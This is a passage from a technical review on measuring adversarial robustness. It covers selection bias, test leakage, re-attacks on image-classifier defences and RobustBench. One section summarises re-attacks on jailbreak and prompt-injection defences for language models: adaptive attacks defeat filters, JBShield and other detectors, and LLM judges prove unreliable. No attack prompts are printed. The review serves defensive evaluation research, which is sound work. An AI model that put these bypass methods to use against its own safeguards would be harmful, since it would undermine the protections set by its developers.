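2. For each model, keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on those images.
3. Keep the better of the two models, again judged on the validation images.
4. Attack all 10,000 test images with a stronger set of attacks, and report the result.

The final set of attacks combined two versions of Auto-PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, with a targeted attack of 200 steps and ten restarts. Running them all at every checkpoint would have taken a great deal of compute, so the experiments used the less demanding PGD attack to guide the selection.

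This rule keeps test data out of the choice of checkpoint and run. But Gowal and colleagues also compared losses, network sizes and activation functions, and they reported those comparisons on the test set. If they used those results to design their final models, the test images influenced the design. With 10,000 test images, the resulting inflation in accuracy was probably small compared with their 3.5-point improvement on the previous best result without extra data.

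Selecting checkpoints with a faster attack can mislead, because some training methods make that attack less effective. Gowal and colleagues found that a large network trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their stronger attacks. Pang and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they let the training attack stop before using all its steps. In one configuration, this raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and barely changed accuracy under PGD (53.58% to 53.22%), so the change looked worthwhile. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%. A developer who attacked validation images only with PGD would have missed this loss. One solution is to use the faster attack to narrow down each run's checkpoints, then compare the remaining candidates on validation images with the stronger attack.

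Recent papers still use attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of hardening methods, follows a procedure close to that of Gowal and colleagues. It runs PGD on a validation set after each epoch to decide when to stop, then uses Auto-PGD and AutoAttack for the final evaluation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests a newer optimiser that improves robustness quickly early in training, although robust overfitting still appeared late in several runs. The paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation data. For defences that must withstand several norms, it recommends counting an image towards that accuracy only if the model withstands attacks in all of them, because a developer who selects on one norm could keep a checkpoint that is weak in another.

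The validation images must also stay out of training. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of checkpoint selection in ordinary training, warns that some early procedures repeatedly drew their "validation" images from the training pool, which can bias the selection and inflate the estimate. In adversarial training this mistake would defeat the purpose of early stopping, because robust error on the training images keeps falling and early stopping would tend to select the last checkpoints, where robust overfitting is worst.

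These newer papers provide evidence that robust overfitting exists, and they support the usual remedy. They are weaker evidence on the size of the selection bias. The most direct estimate of that is still the 0.2 points measured by Rice and colleagues.

### Scoring a model on the inputs used to retrain it

Researchers in software testing often harden a model by generating inputs it gets wrong, treating these as bugs, and retraining the model on them. Each generated input starts from an existing image, called a seed. A developer who retrains on attacked versions of the seeds and then scores the model on the same seeds has trained on the test images.

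In the preprint *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) examined 30 papers published in leading software-engineering venues between 2018 and 2022. Nine of them retrained a model, and seven of those nine scored the retrained model on the same seeds used to generate the retraining data. The other two kept part of the test set separate. None followed the preprint's recommendation to draw all retraining data from the training set and use the test set only for evaluation. The count shows that this kind of leakage was common in one research community, but it does not describe adversarial defences in general, because some of the nine papers aimed to improve clean accuracy rather than robustness.

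Ghamizi and colleagues then measured the effect on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. They trained each model for another 40 epochs on ordinary training images, selected seeds and PGD versions of those seeds. Three of their selection methods appear in both the clean and the leaky experiments:

- DeepGini selects images on which the model's output probabilities are uncertain.
- LSA selects images that produce unusual signals inside the network.
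- Neuron coverage selects images that together activate many of the network's internal units.

They evaluated each result with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. In the table, "separate" means the scored images were not used in the retraining, and "leaked" means they were used as the seeds. "Standard" is a model without a defence, and the other names refer to hardened models.

| Model | Before | DeepGini, separate | DeepGini, leaked | LSA, separate | LSA, leaked | Coverage, separate | Coverage, leaked |
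|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.1% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 47.0% | 58.6% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 57.4% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 44.7% | 54.7% | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 57.6% | 96.2% | 63.9% | 92.4% | 57.0% | 87.4% |

Retraining with neuron coverage reduced the Carmon model's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 50.4% on separate images, but its score on leaked images was 62.7%. Retraining with DeepGini reduced Gowal28's robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.6%, but its leaked score was 96.2%. In seven of the nine comparisons that involve a hardened model, leakage made a loss look like a gain, so a developer who relied on the leaked scores would have replaced a model with a less robust one.

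A much simpler approach, ordinary adversarial training for the same 40 epochs without any of the selection methods, gave 62.2% for Gowal28 and 57.8% for Carmon on separate images. Both results are better than DeepGini's, so selecting seeds with DeepGini made retraining less effective. Ordinary adversarial training would have looked far worse next to the leaked score of 96.2%.

The Engstrom losses of around two points and the half-point gain for Gowal28 with LSA could be due to chance. The "before" scores match RobustBench results for the full test set, while the later ones come from 1,000 images and have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Ghamizi and colleagues found a standard deviation below one point when they repeated their experiments five times, but this measures variation between training runs, not between samples of images. Neither source of variation can explain the inflation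 of nine points or more in the hardened models.

The evaluation attack also needs checking, because one of their other results looks wrong. After ordinary adversarial training, the Standard model kept 85.0% accuracy under PGD but only 68.9% under FGSM, which should be the weaker attack. Its clean accuracy was 86.5%, so PGD had almost no effect. They could have reused PGD images computed on the undefended model. AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 36.6%, which suggests they recomputed the AutoAttack images on the trained model. Since the leakage comparison uses AutoAttack throughout, the PGD problem probably does not affect it.

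### Why the two mistakes differ so much in size

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) uses the term "multi-test leakage" for repeatedly evaluating on the same data and using the results to choose models and settings. Choosing a checkpoint on test images is a mild case because very little information passes from the images to the model. Picking one of 200 checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 200$, or 7.6, bits from the test set. The test images have not influenced any checkpoint's weights, so the developer can correct the answer on a particular image only by switching to another checkpoint, which also changes the answers on many other images, improving some and worsening others.

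Retraining on the test images removes this limit. The labels of 1,000 images in ten classes can contain about 3,300 bits, and the training algorithm also uses the pixels. It can adjust the weights for each image separately in every epoch. Gowal28 has about 36 million weights, which gives it ample capacity to learn individual images and the perturbations around them. Robustness learned this way may not carry over to other images.

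Inflation depends on how well the model learns the leaked images. With DeepGini and leakage, clean accuracy was 70.3% for Standard, 93.2% for Engstrom, 97.2% for Carmon and 99.7% for Gowal28. Inflation in robust accuracy followed the same order, at 6.5, 11.6, 16.8 and 38.6 points. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if memorised images caused the inflation. Ghamizi and colleagues do not say how often each model trained on the images later used to score it, so differences in exposure may also have contributed.

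Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, varied that exposure directly, though in a task without adversarial attacks. They trained CodeT5+, a language model for program code, to find security flaws in three datasets, splitting each into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They then trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses flaws or raises false alarms. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

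A straight line is what memorisation should produce. If a model scores $s_1$ on test items it has trained on and $s_0$ on the others, and a share $q$ of the test set has leaked, its overall score is roughly

$$s_0+q\,(s_1-s_0)$$

This is exact for accuracy and approximate for F1. A gain of 0.08 to 0.11 at $q=0.2$ implies that the model scored about 0.4 to 0.55 higher on the leaked items than on the rest. If the same relation held for robust accuracy, with a gap of 40 points, leaking 50 of 10,000 test images into training would inflate the score by 0.2 points, as much as the choice of checkpoint did for Rice and colleagues.

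## Re-attacks: what published defences lost under stronger attacks

In a re-attack, independent researchers run a different attack on an unchanged defence, usually with the same test data. Ghamizi and colleagues instead kept the attack fixed and changed which images the model had trained on. Since 2018, re-attacks have lowered the measured robustness of more than 30 published defences, often to almost zero.

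### What the comparison measures

Suppose the developers of a defence $f$ measured an accuracy of $A_{\text{old}}$ under attack, and a second team with a better attack measured $A_{\text{new}}$ on the same images. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy for those images, so the attack error in the original evaluation was at least

$$A_{\text{old}}(f)-A_{\text{new}}(f)$$

Any selection bias is the same in the accuracy under the original attack and the accuracy under the stronger one, so it cancels out of the difference. A large drop shows that the original attack was weak, but not whether the developers used the test images to choose the defence.

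A re-attack that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because another team might still break the defence. None of the studies below chose published defences at random, so their failure rates do not apply directly to the whole literature.

### Gradient masking in the defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted 13 papers on defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Nine of the papers claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, and Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences within the budgets that the developers had set.

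Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Four of those fell to 0% accuracy, and two fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, DefenseGAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, kept 55%. Some developers had proposed combining their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% its developers had measured. Cascade adversarial training, which also trains on perturbations made for an earlier model, kept 15% accuracy when the attack's perturbations were limited to about half the usual size.

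Athalye and colleagues traced gradient masking to steps without useful derivatives, to randomness, and to long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. For the first, they approximated the step when computing the gradient, and for the second, they averaged the gradient over random draws. Both methods are now standard. When they also used the approximation to compute the prediction, the attack became much weaker or useless.

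Long chains of computation arise when a defence runs its own optimisation on each image, for example to find the nearest image that a generative model can produce. Call that process $g$. Instead of computing gradients through $g$, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves alone:

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for all }z$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ and submits $h(z)$. The defence leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker can ignore $g$ and follow the gradient through $h$ and the classifier.

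Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is performing badly:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. HopSkipJump did this in HEART's tutorial, probably because of a poor setting rather than masking.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
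- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful, as happened with ReACT-CLIP.

A developer can check for all of these signs without designing a new attack. But Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them still needs to be tested against a strong attack.

### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), hardly any developers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 from three leading conferences. They chose defences that each illustrated a clear idea, left out near-duplicates, and reported on every defence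 they picked.

All 13 defences lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Before publication, Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their code or adversarial examples with the developers. Every team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked, so faulty copies of the defences are unlikely to explain the losses.

The original evaluations often failed because the developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what their own defence changed. One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which its developers intended to disrupt gradients. A tiny change in the input can change which signals are kept, so the gradient at one point doesn't reliably predict how the function behaves nearby. For functions like this, Tramèr and colleagues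 sometimes found that a black-box method worked better than a white-box one.

Other attacks optimised the wrong objective. Suppose an attack on a classifier with a detector maximises the sum of two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for escaping the detector, and needs at least 2 on each to succeed. An image that scores 10 and 0 has a higher total than one that scores 3 and 3, but the detector catches it, so even a perfect search would return the wrong image. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function like this inconsistent, and more steps or restarts cannot fix it.

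Weak attacks can also make a defence less robust when they are used in training. Several developers had combined a new component with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was more robust than either part alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The new component had weakened the attack used during training, so the model never learned to resist strong perturbations.

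They needed no new techniques for these attacks, which were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. But no single method would have worked in all 13 cases. They describe six recurring approaches, none of which appears in more than seven cases, and conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### How far AutoAttack gets

AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench, tests that conclusion. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, used the same settings for every dataset, model and norm. AutoAttack needed about as much computation as the original evaluations did on average, so the comparison did not depend on using much more computation. On some classifiers, one or more of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well.

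A defence by Mustafa and colleagues shows why the variety of attacks matters. Its accuracy was 32.32% under the PGD attack its developers had used, 8.16% under Auto-PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, another attack in the set. An evaluator who had stopped at Auto-PGD would have caught most of the error but still reported about 8% robust accuracy for a defence with less than 1%.

AutoAttack is a good way to expose weak evaluations, but a later attack may lower the accuracy it reports. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench allows for this by listing a "best known accuracy" next to the AutoAttack result for each of its more than 120 models.

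### Planting an adversarial example to test the attack

Each new defence needs its own re-attack, which takes expert work. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a check that takes less work. They alter the model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then test whether the developer's attack finds it.

They call this the binarisation test. It treats a network as a stack of layers that turn an image into features, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into a label. For each test image $x$, the tester does the following:

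1. Draw random points well inside the budget, closer to $x$ than $\xi\varepsilon$ for some $\xi<1$, and other random points at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the features of all these points with the original layers. Train a new linear layer to label $x$ and the inner points 0 and the outer points 1. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
3. Run the developer's attack on this two-class model, starting from $x$. Every outer point is an adversarial example within the budget, so a sound attack should succeed.
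4. For comparison, try about as many random points as the attack made queries to the model.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits match the original range, because very large or very small logits can by themselves make an attack fail.

Defences with detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the detector misses the planted examples. In the second, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

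Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken 11 of these, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The original attack failed the test for 11 of the 13 defences.

The two newly broken defences show how the test can help find the fault in an evaluation. For the defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because of a bug. The network's batch-normalisation layers kept updating their averages during the evaluation, so the model changed while it was under attack. With those layers frozen and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

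The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### What the binarisation test misses

Two weak evaluations passed the test. In one, for a defence called EMPIR, the attack was sound, but the developers had set it to push each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. If the model was already wrong, the attack could push the image back to the right answer and raise the score. This mistake doesn't show up in the test because the altered model labels every starting image correctly.

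In the other case, the test was too easy for a pass to mean much, because random points succeeded on more than 75% of the images. The test's difficulty depends on the number of planted points and on how close the new layer's boundary is to them. For the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, FAB kept a perfect score as the boundary moved closer, while the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD dropped.

This flexibility creates its own selection problem. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, which means adjusting the test until it produces the desired result. To guard against this, a pass counts only if the attack does much better than random points do.

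The 11 out of 13 is also a detection rate without a false alarm rate, like the one Talluri reports for Auto-ART. All 13 original evaluations were too weak, so they could not show how often a sound evaluation would fail the test. Four of the improved attacks also failed it, although they had broken their targets. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that still stronger attacks exist, which is plausible, but an attack that fails the test can still be useful.

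### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models have a similar record. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developers meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, so a weak attack makes this number too low.

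Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-attacked 12 recent defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They kept the developers' own test procedures where they could and added some benchmarks. Most of the developers had reported success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and human attackers, and adapted the attack to each defence. Their automated attacks gave these results:

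| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
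| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, uses a hidden task to check for tampering. Nasr and colleagues measured it differently, by the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. When they redirected the model to that task, its accuracy was over 80%, about the same as an undefended model's.

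Three of the defences have a direct comparison on the same benchmark. Standard attacks on it succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differ.

More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in a red-teaming competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. The participants' result counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, so it is the right figure for a worst-case claim but does not describe a typical attacker.

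Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, so their results show that successful attacks exist, but not that these attacks are common or need little computing power. They think detectors can still be worth deploying to stop unsophisticated attackers.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

A 2026 re-evaluation examined JBShield, a defence that detects jailbreaks from a language model's internal signals. It computes one score for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including against an attack modified to target the detector.

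In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own adaptive attack and reached a 53.4% success rate on the same model, Llama-3-8B. This rate leaves out 12 of the 100 harmful requests, for which the attack produced no candidate prompt; the attack succeeded on 47 of the full 100. JBShield's second stage, which is meant to steer the model back to safe behaviour, reduced the successes to 27.

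Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It compares the model's internal signals for a prompt, at three layers and five positions, with those for ordinary prompts, and flags outliers. It caught all 164 attack prompts they tested. But they designed it after studying how this same attack shows up inside the model, so the result mostly confirms that they described the attack correctly.

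Nine other jailbreak methods provide a fairer test. RTV detected an average of 90% of the prompts from these methods, and JBShield detected 95%. JBShield had an advantage because it calibrates on examples of each method, while RTV calibrates without any jailbreak examples. Despite its 90% average, RTV detected only 58% of the prompts from one method and 72% from another.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and their best attempt succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (Wilson interval 3% to 14%). That is much better than JBShield's result, and the attack needed 13 times as many steps. But Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence, as the developers of nearly all the defences in the 2020 study had done. An independent re-attack would be more convincing.

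Derya and Sunar also set the detector's threshold on the test data in one of their checks. To see how many calibration prompts RTV needs, they adjusted the threshold each time so that 5% of the ordinary test prompts triggered an alarm. They then observe that the false alarm rate stays close to 5%, which their procedure guarantees. In their main description of RTV, they set the threshold on separate calibration prompts instead.

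### Judges that cannot tell whether an attack worked

Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels. But deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to do it. A faulty judge adds measurement error even when the attack is strong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with people's. It applies five attack methods to four open-weight models and uses one judge to pick out answers that look harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced sample of the labelled answers, did little better than chance.

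"Coin flip" describes the judges' performance only on these difficult cases. People labelled only answers that the first judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. For the same reason, the study cannot show how often the first judge missed harmful answers.

Attackers who try many times can profit from a judge's mistakes without intending to. If a judge wrongly flags a share $\varphi$ of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

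$$1-(1-\varphi)^N$$

With $\varphi=1\%$ and 100 attempts, this is already 63%. Best-of-N, one method in the study, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

Missing harmful answers is the more dangerous mistake for a developer choosing among defences. If a judge tends to miss harmful answers written in a certain style, a defence that makes the model write in that style will look safe, and the developer will pick it. This is selection on measurement error again, and new test prompts would not remove it. Polling several judges would not solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

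The paper proposes keeping only the 41 requests on which judges are most accurate, which raises average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Those requests were chosen using the same labels that the 70% is measured on, so selection inflates it somewhat. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, which does not have this problem.

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so unreliable judges are unlikely to explain their results. Derya and Sunar relied on an automated judge, so their count of 47 is less certain. But JBShield's detector let through all 88 candidate prompts behind that count, and that result did not involve a judge.

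### Would a clean data split have exposed the failures?

Choosing every setting on separate validation images would almost certainly not have prevented the overestimate for the defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The bug in the batch-normalisation layers would have affected the attack on new images in the same way, so developers would still have reported about 60% robust accuracy when the true figure was 1% or less.

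Derya and Sunar first tested JBShield with an attack that did not take the detector into account. It succeeded on 6 of 98 candidate prompts built from new requests and on 1 of 99 built from JBShield's own test set. Their adaptive attack succeeded on 47 of 100 new requests and 46 of 100 from the test set, so changing the attack mattered far more than changing the data. Recalibrating JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt did not help, as the attack's success rate stayed between 44% and 64%.

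RPO is a less clear case, because its developers optimised the protective prompt against known attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider overfitting to small, fixed sets of attacks a serious risk for defences of this sort. RPO would probably have passed a test based on a random split of such a set, because both halves would contain the same kinds of attack. Keeping a whole attack method out of development would have been more likely to reveal overfitting, but nobody has run that experiment on RPO.

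### What remains of a broken defence

A successful re-attack refutes a robustness claim, but the idea behind the defence may still have some value. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the techniques they defeated have no merit, and they think some versions might improve robustness. JBShield's second stage supports this view, since it stopped 20 of the 47 attacks that had got past the detector.

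But a developer can't tell from a weak evaluation which ideas are worth keeping. The combinations that made adversarial training worse had also looked like improvements. To find out whether a component helps, the developer has to compare the model's robustness with and without it, recrafting an equally strong attack for each version. Zimmermann and colleagues would assume that the defence is not robust until the developer shows otherwise with such a test.

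## Fresh test data, held-out attacks and hidden tests

Re-attacks cannot show whether developers used the test images to choose a defence. Checking this requires a test that the developers could not have used to select it, such as newly collected inputs, an attack that played no part in development, or a test that the organisers keep hidden until the developers have frozen the defence.

### What RobustBench asks of a new entry

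RobustBench runs the same strong attack on every model, but it does not use fresh images. It tests CIFAR-10 models on the usual 10,000 public test images. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and published their identifiers. A developer can therefore run the official evaluation on the same images as often as they like before submitting.

The entry rules require a model to have generally nonzero gradients, give the same answer every time it sees the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming more robust. The developers must also publish a paper and share the model's weights, at least privately. Croce and colleagues repeat the evaluation themselves and mark a result as unverified if they have no weights to test.

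A warning appears if Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box parts have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check because of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

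None of the rules requires developers to say how they chose the model. The record for each entry in Croce and colleagues' software has fields for the architecture, the budget, the use of extra training data and the accuracy that the paper reported, but none for the validation set or the number of candidates tried. The submission form also lacks these two fields, as can be seen in the one completed by the GitHub user mrteymoorian (2024), in *[New Model] &lt;Amini2024MeanSparse&gt;*. That form lists five models modified by MeanSparse, a method that alters a network's internal signals after training. Readers have to look in the accompanying paper to find out which images the developers used to choose the settings.

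The same five models also show how much the attack still matters at the top of the leaderboard. The form gives AutoAttack scores. The README distributed with RobustBench gives lower figures for what appear to be the same models, with clean accuracies that match to within 0.06 points:

| Model and test | AutoAttack score on the form | Robust accuracy in the README | Place in the README |
|---|---|---|---|
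| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 72.78% | 68.94% | 7 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm | 87.28% | 84.33% | 2 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100, maximum norm | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, maximum norm | 62.12% | 58.92% | 3 |

Someone probably found a better attack. For older entries, the README lists the best known accuracy instead of the AutoAttack score. If it does the same here, AutoAttack overstated these models' robustness by at least two to four points, enough to rank four of them first when none should have been. Bunzel's 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack figure in the first row.

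A copy of the README from May 2026 lists the best CIFAR-10 model at 73.71% under the maximum norm, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021. It includes 75 hardened models in that category, none newer than 2024, and may lag behind the live website. Many of their scores are very close. Seven models lie between 52.86% and 53.74%, and the top two models on ImageNet differ by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. A selection bias of a few tenths of a point could reorder models this close, but it could not explain the seven-point rise since 2021.

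### Newly collected images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of reuse had made the standard test sets less reliable by collecting new ones. For CIFAR-10.1, they took about 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they did the same for ImageNet.

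Every model they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But a drop alone does not show overuse of the old test set. Let $\hat R$ be a model's accuracy on a particular test set and $R$ its accuracy on all images of the same kind. Then

$$\hat R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{new}}=\left[\hat R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}\right]+\left[R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}}\right]+\left[R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{new}}\right]$$

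The first bracket contains the selection bias, the second contains any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the third contains the sampling error of the new test set. Of these, only the selection bias would be a sign of overuse.

Recht and colleagues separated the first two by comparing models. On average, each extra point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.7 extra points on the new test set, CIFAR-10.1, and for ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. If developers had fitted their models to the old test images, part of each improvement would have disappeared on new ones, so each extra point would have brought less than one point. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new test sets. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

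This makes harder images the better explanation, but it does not rule out a small bias shared by all the models, because such a bias would lower every score on the new images without changing the slope.

The ImageNet experiment also showed how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from one pool of candidates, using different rules for how many human annotators had to agree that an image matched its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on one, 3 points lower on another and 2 points higher on the third.

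*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop to noise in those annotations. With only a few annotators per image, some difficult images receive more votes than they would from a larger group. If the candidate pool contains a larger share of difficult images than the original test set did, matching the two by vote count selects too many of them. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained, so less of the drop could be due to overuse of the old test set.

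### Whether robust models keep their order

These experiments measured clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues ran the corresponding test under attack, using AutoAttack at the original budget on hardened CIFAR-10 models. They used three other datasets: CIFAR-10.1; CINIC-10, which includes images from another source; and CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and similar damage to the original photographs. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on all three.

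*OODRobustBench* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended this to 706 hardened models. They tested the models under 23 changes in the images, from newly collected photographs to artificial corruptions, and 6 changes in the kind of attack. Robust accuracy often fell sharply, but it remained strongly and almost linearly related to robust accuracy on the original test set. Li and colleagues used this relationship to predict that existing training methods would not reach high robustness on shifted images, even if they kept improving on the standard ones.

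A strong relationship across hundreds of models supports the broad ranking. It is much weaker evidence for the order of models with similar scores, because models that range from very weak to very strong will produce a good straight line even if those within a point of each other swap places. Some shifts also reverse the order of models whose scores are further apart. In an example from Croce and colleagues, on 1,000 images with heavy fog and no attack, the model of Rice and colleagues got 22.0% right and one by Engstrom and colleagues got 38.8%, although the first is four points more robust on the leaderboard. An unhardened model got 74.4%. Averaged over all the corruptions, however, adversarial training helps.

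CIFAR-10.1 is also too small to detect the bias from choosing a checkpoint on test images. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the difference between a score on its 2,000 images and one on the original 10,000 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, six times the bias that Rice and colleagues found. Even with a million new images, the bias would be hidden if the new set were a few points harder or easier than the original.

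A random split avoids the difficulty problem because both halves come from the same source. The developer can set aside half of the test images before starting work, then score the final model once on each half. For ImageNet, a developer could choose among defences on some of the 45,000 validation images that RobustBench does not use, provided those images stayed out of training. Newly collected images can also show whether the defence still works when the photographs change a little.

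### New harmful requests and unfamiliar attacks

Fresh inputs do not help if the developer has tuned the defence to a familiar attack. Croce and colleagues recognise this risk for AutoAttack, which every developer can run in advance, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

Attack developers can overfit too. Most test a new attack on the same two hardened networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. When Croce and colleagues compared the best attacks on the Mądry network, the top two differed by 0.03 points of robust accuracy. An attack tuned to that network may do poorly against other defences, and its developer would notice only by testing it on models that weren't used to design it.

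For language models, the closest equivalent of a test image is a harmful request. *HarmBench* by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) contains 510 such requests, called behaviours, and compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It reserves 100 behaviours for validation and 410 for testing. Developers of attacks and defences are supposed to tune on the validation behaviours and report results on the test behaviours.

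Mazeika and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own defence, R2D2, a form of adversarial training for language models. R2D2 trains against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. It keeps a pool of requests with these strings added, updates the strings as the model changes, and trains the model to refuse the requests. The training requests came from a separate list, so the test behaviours were new to the defence.

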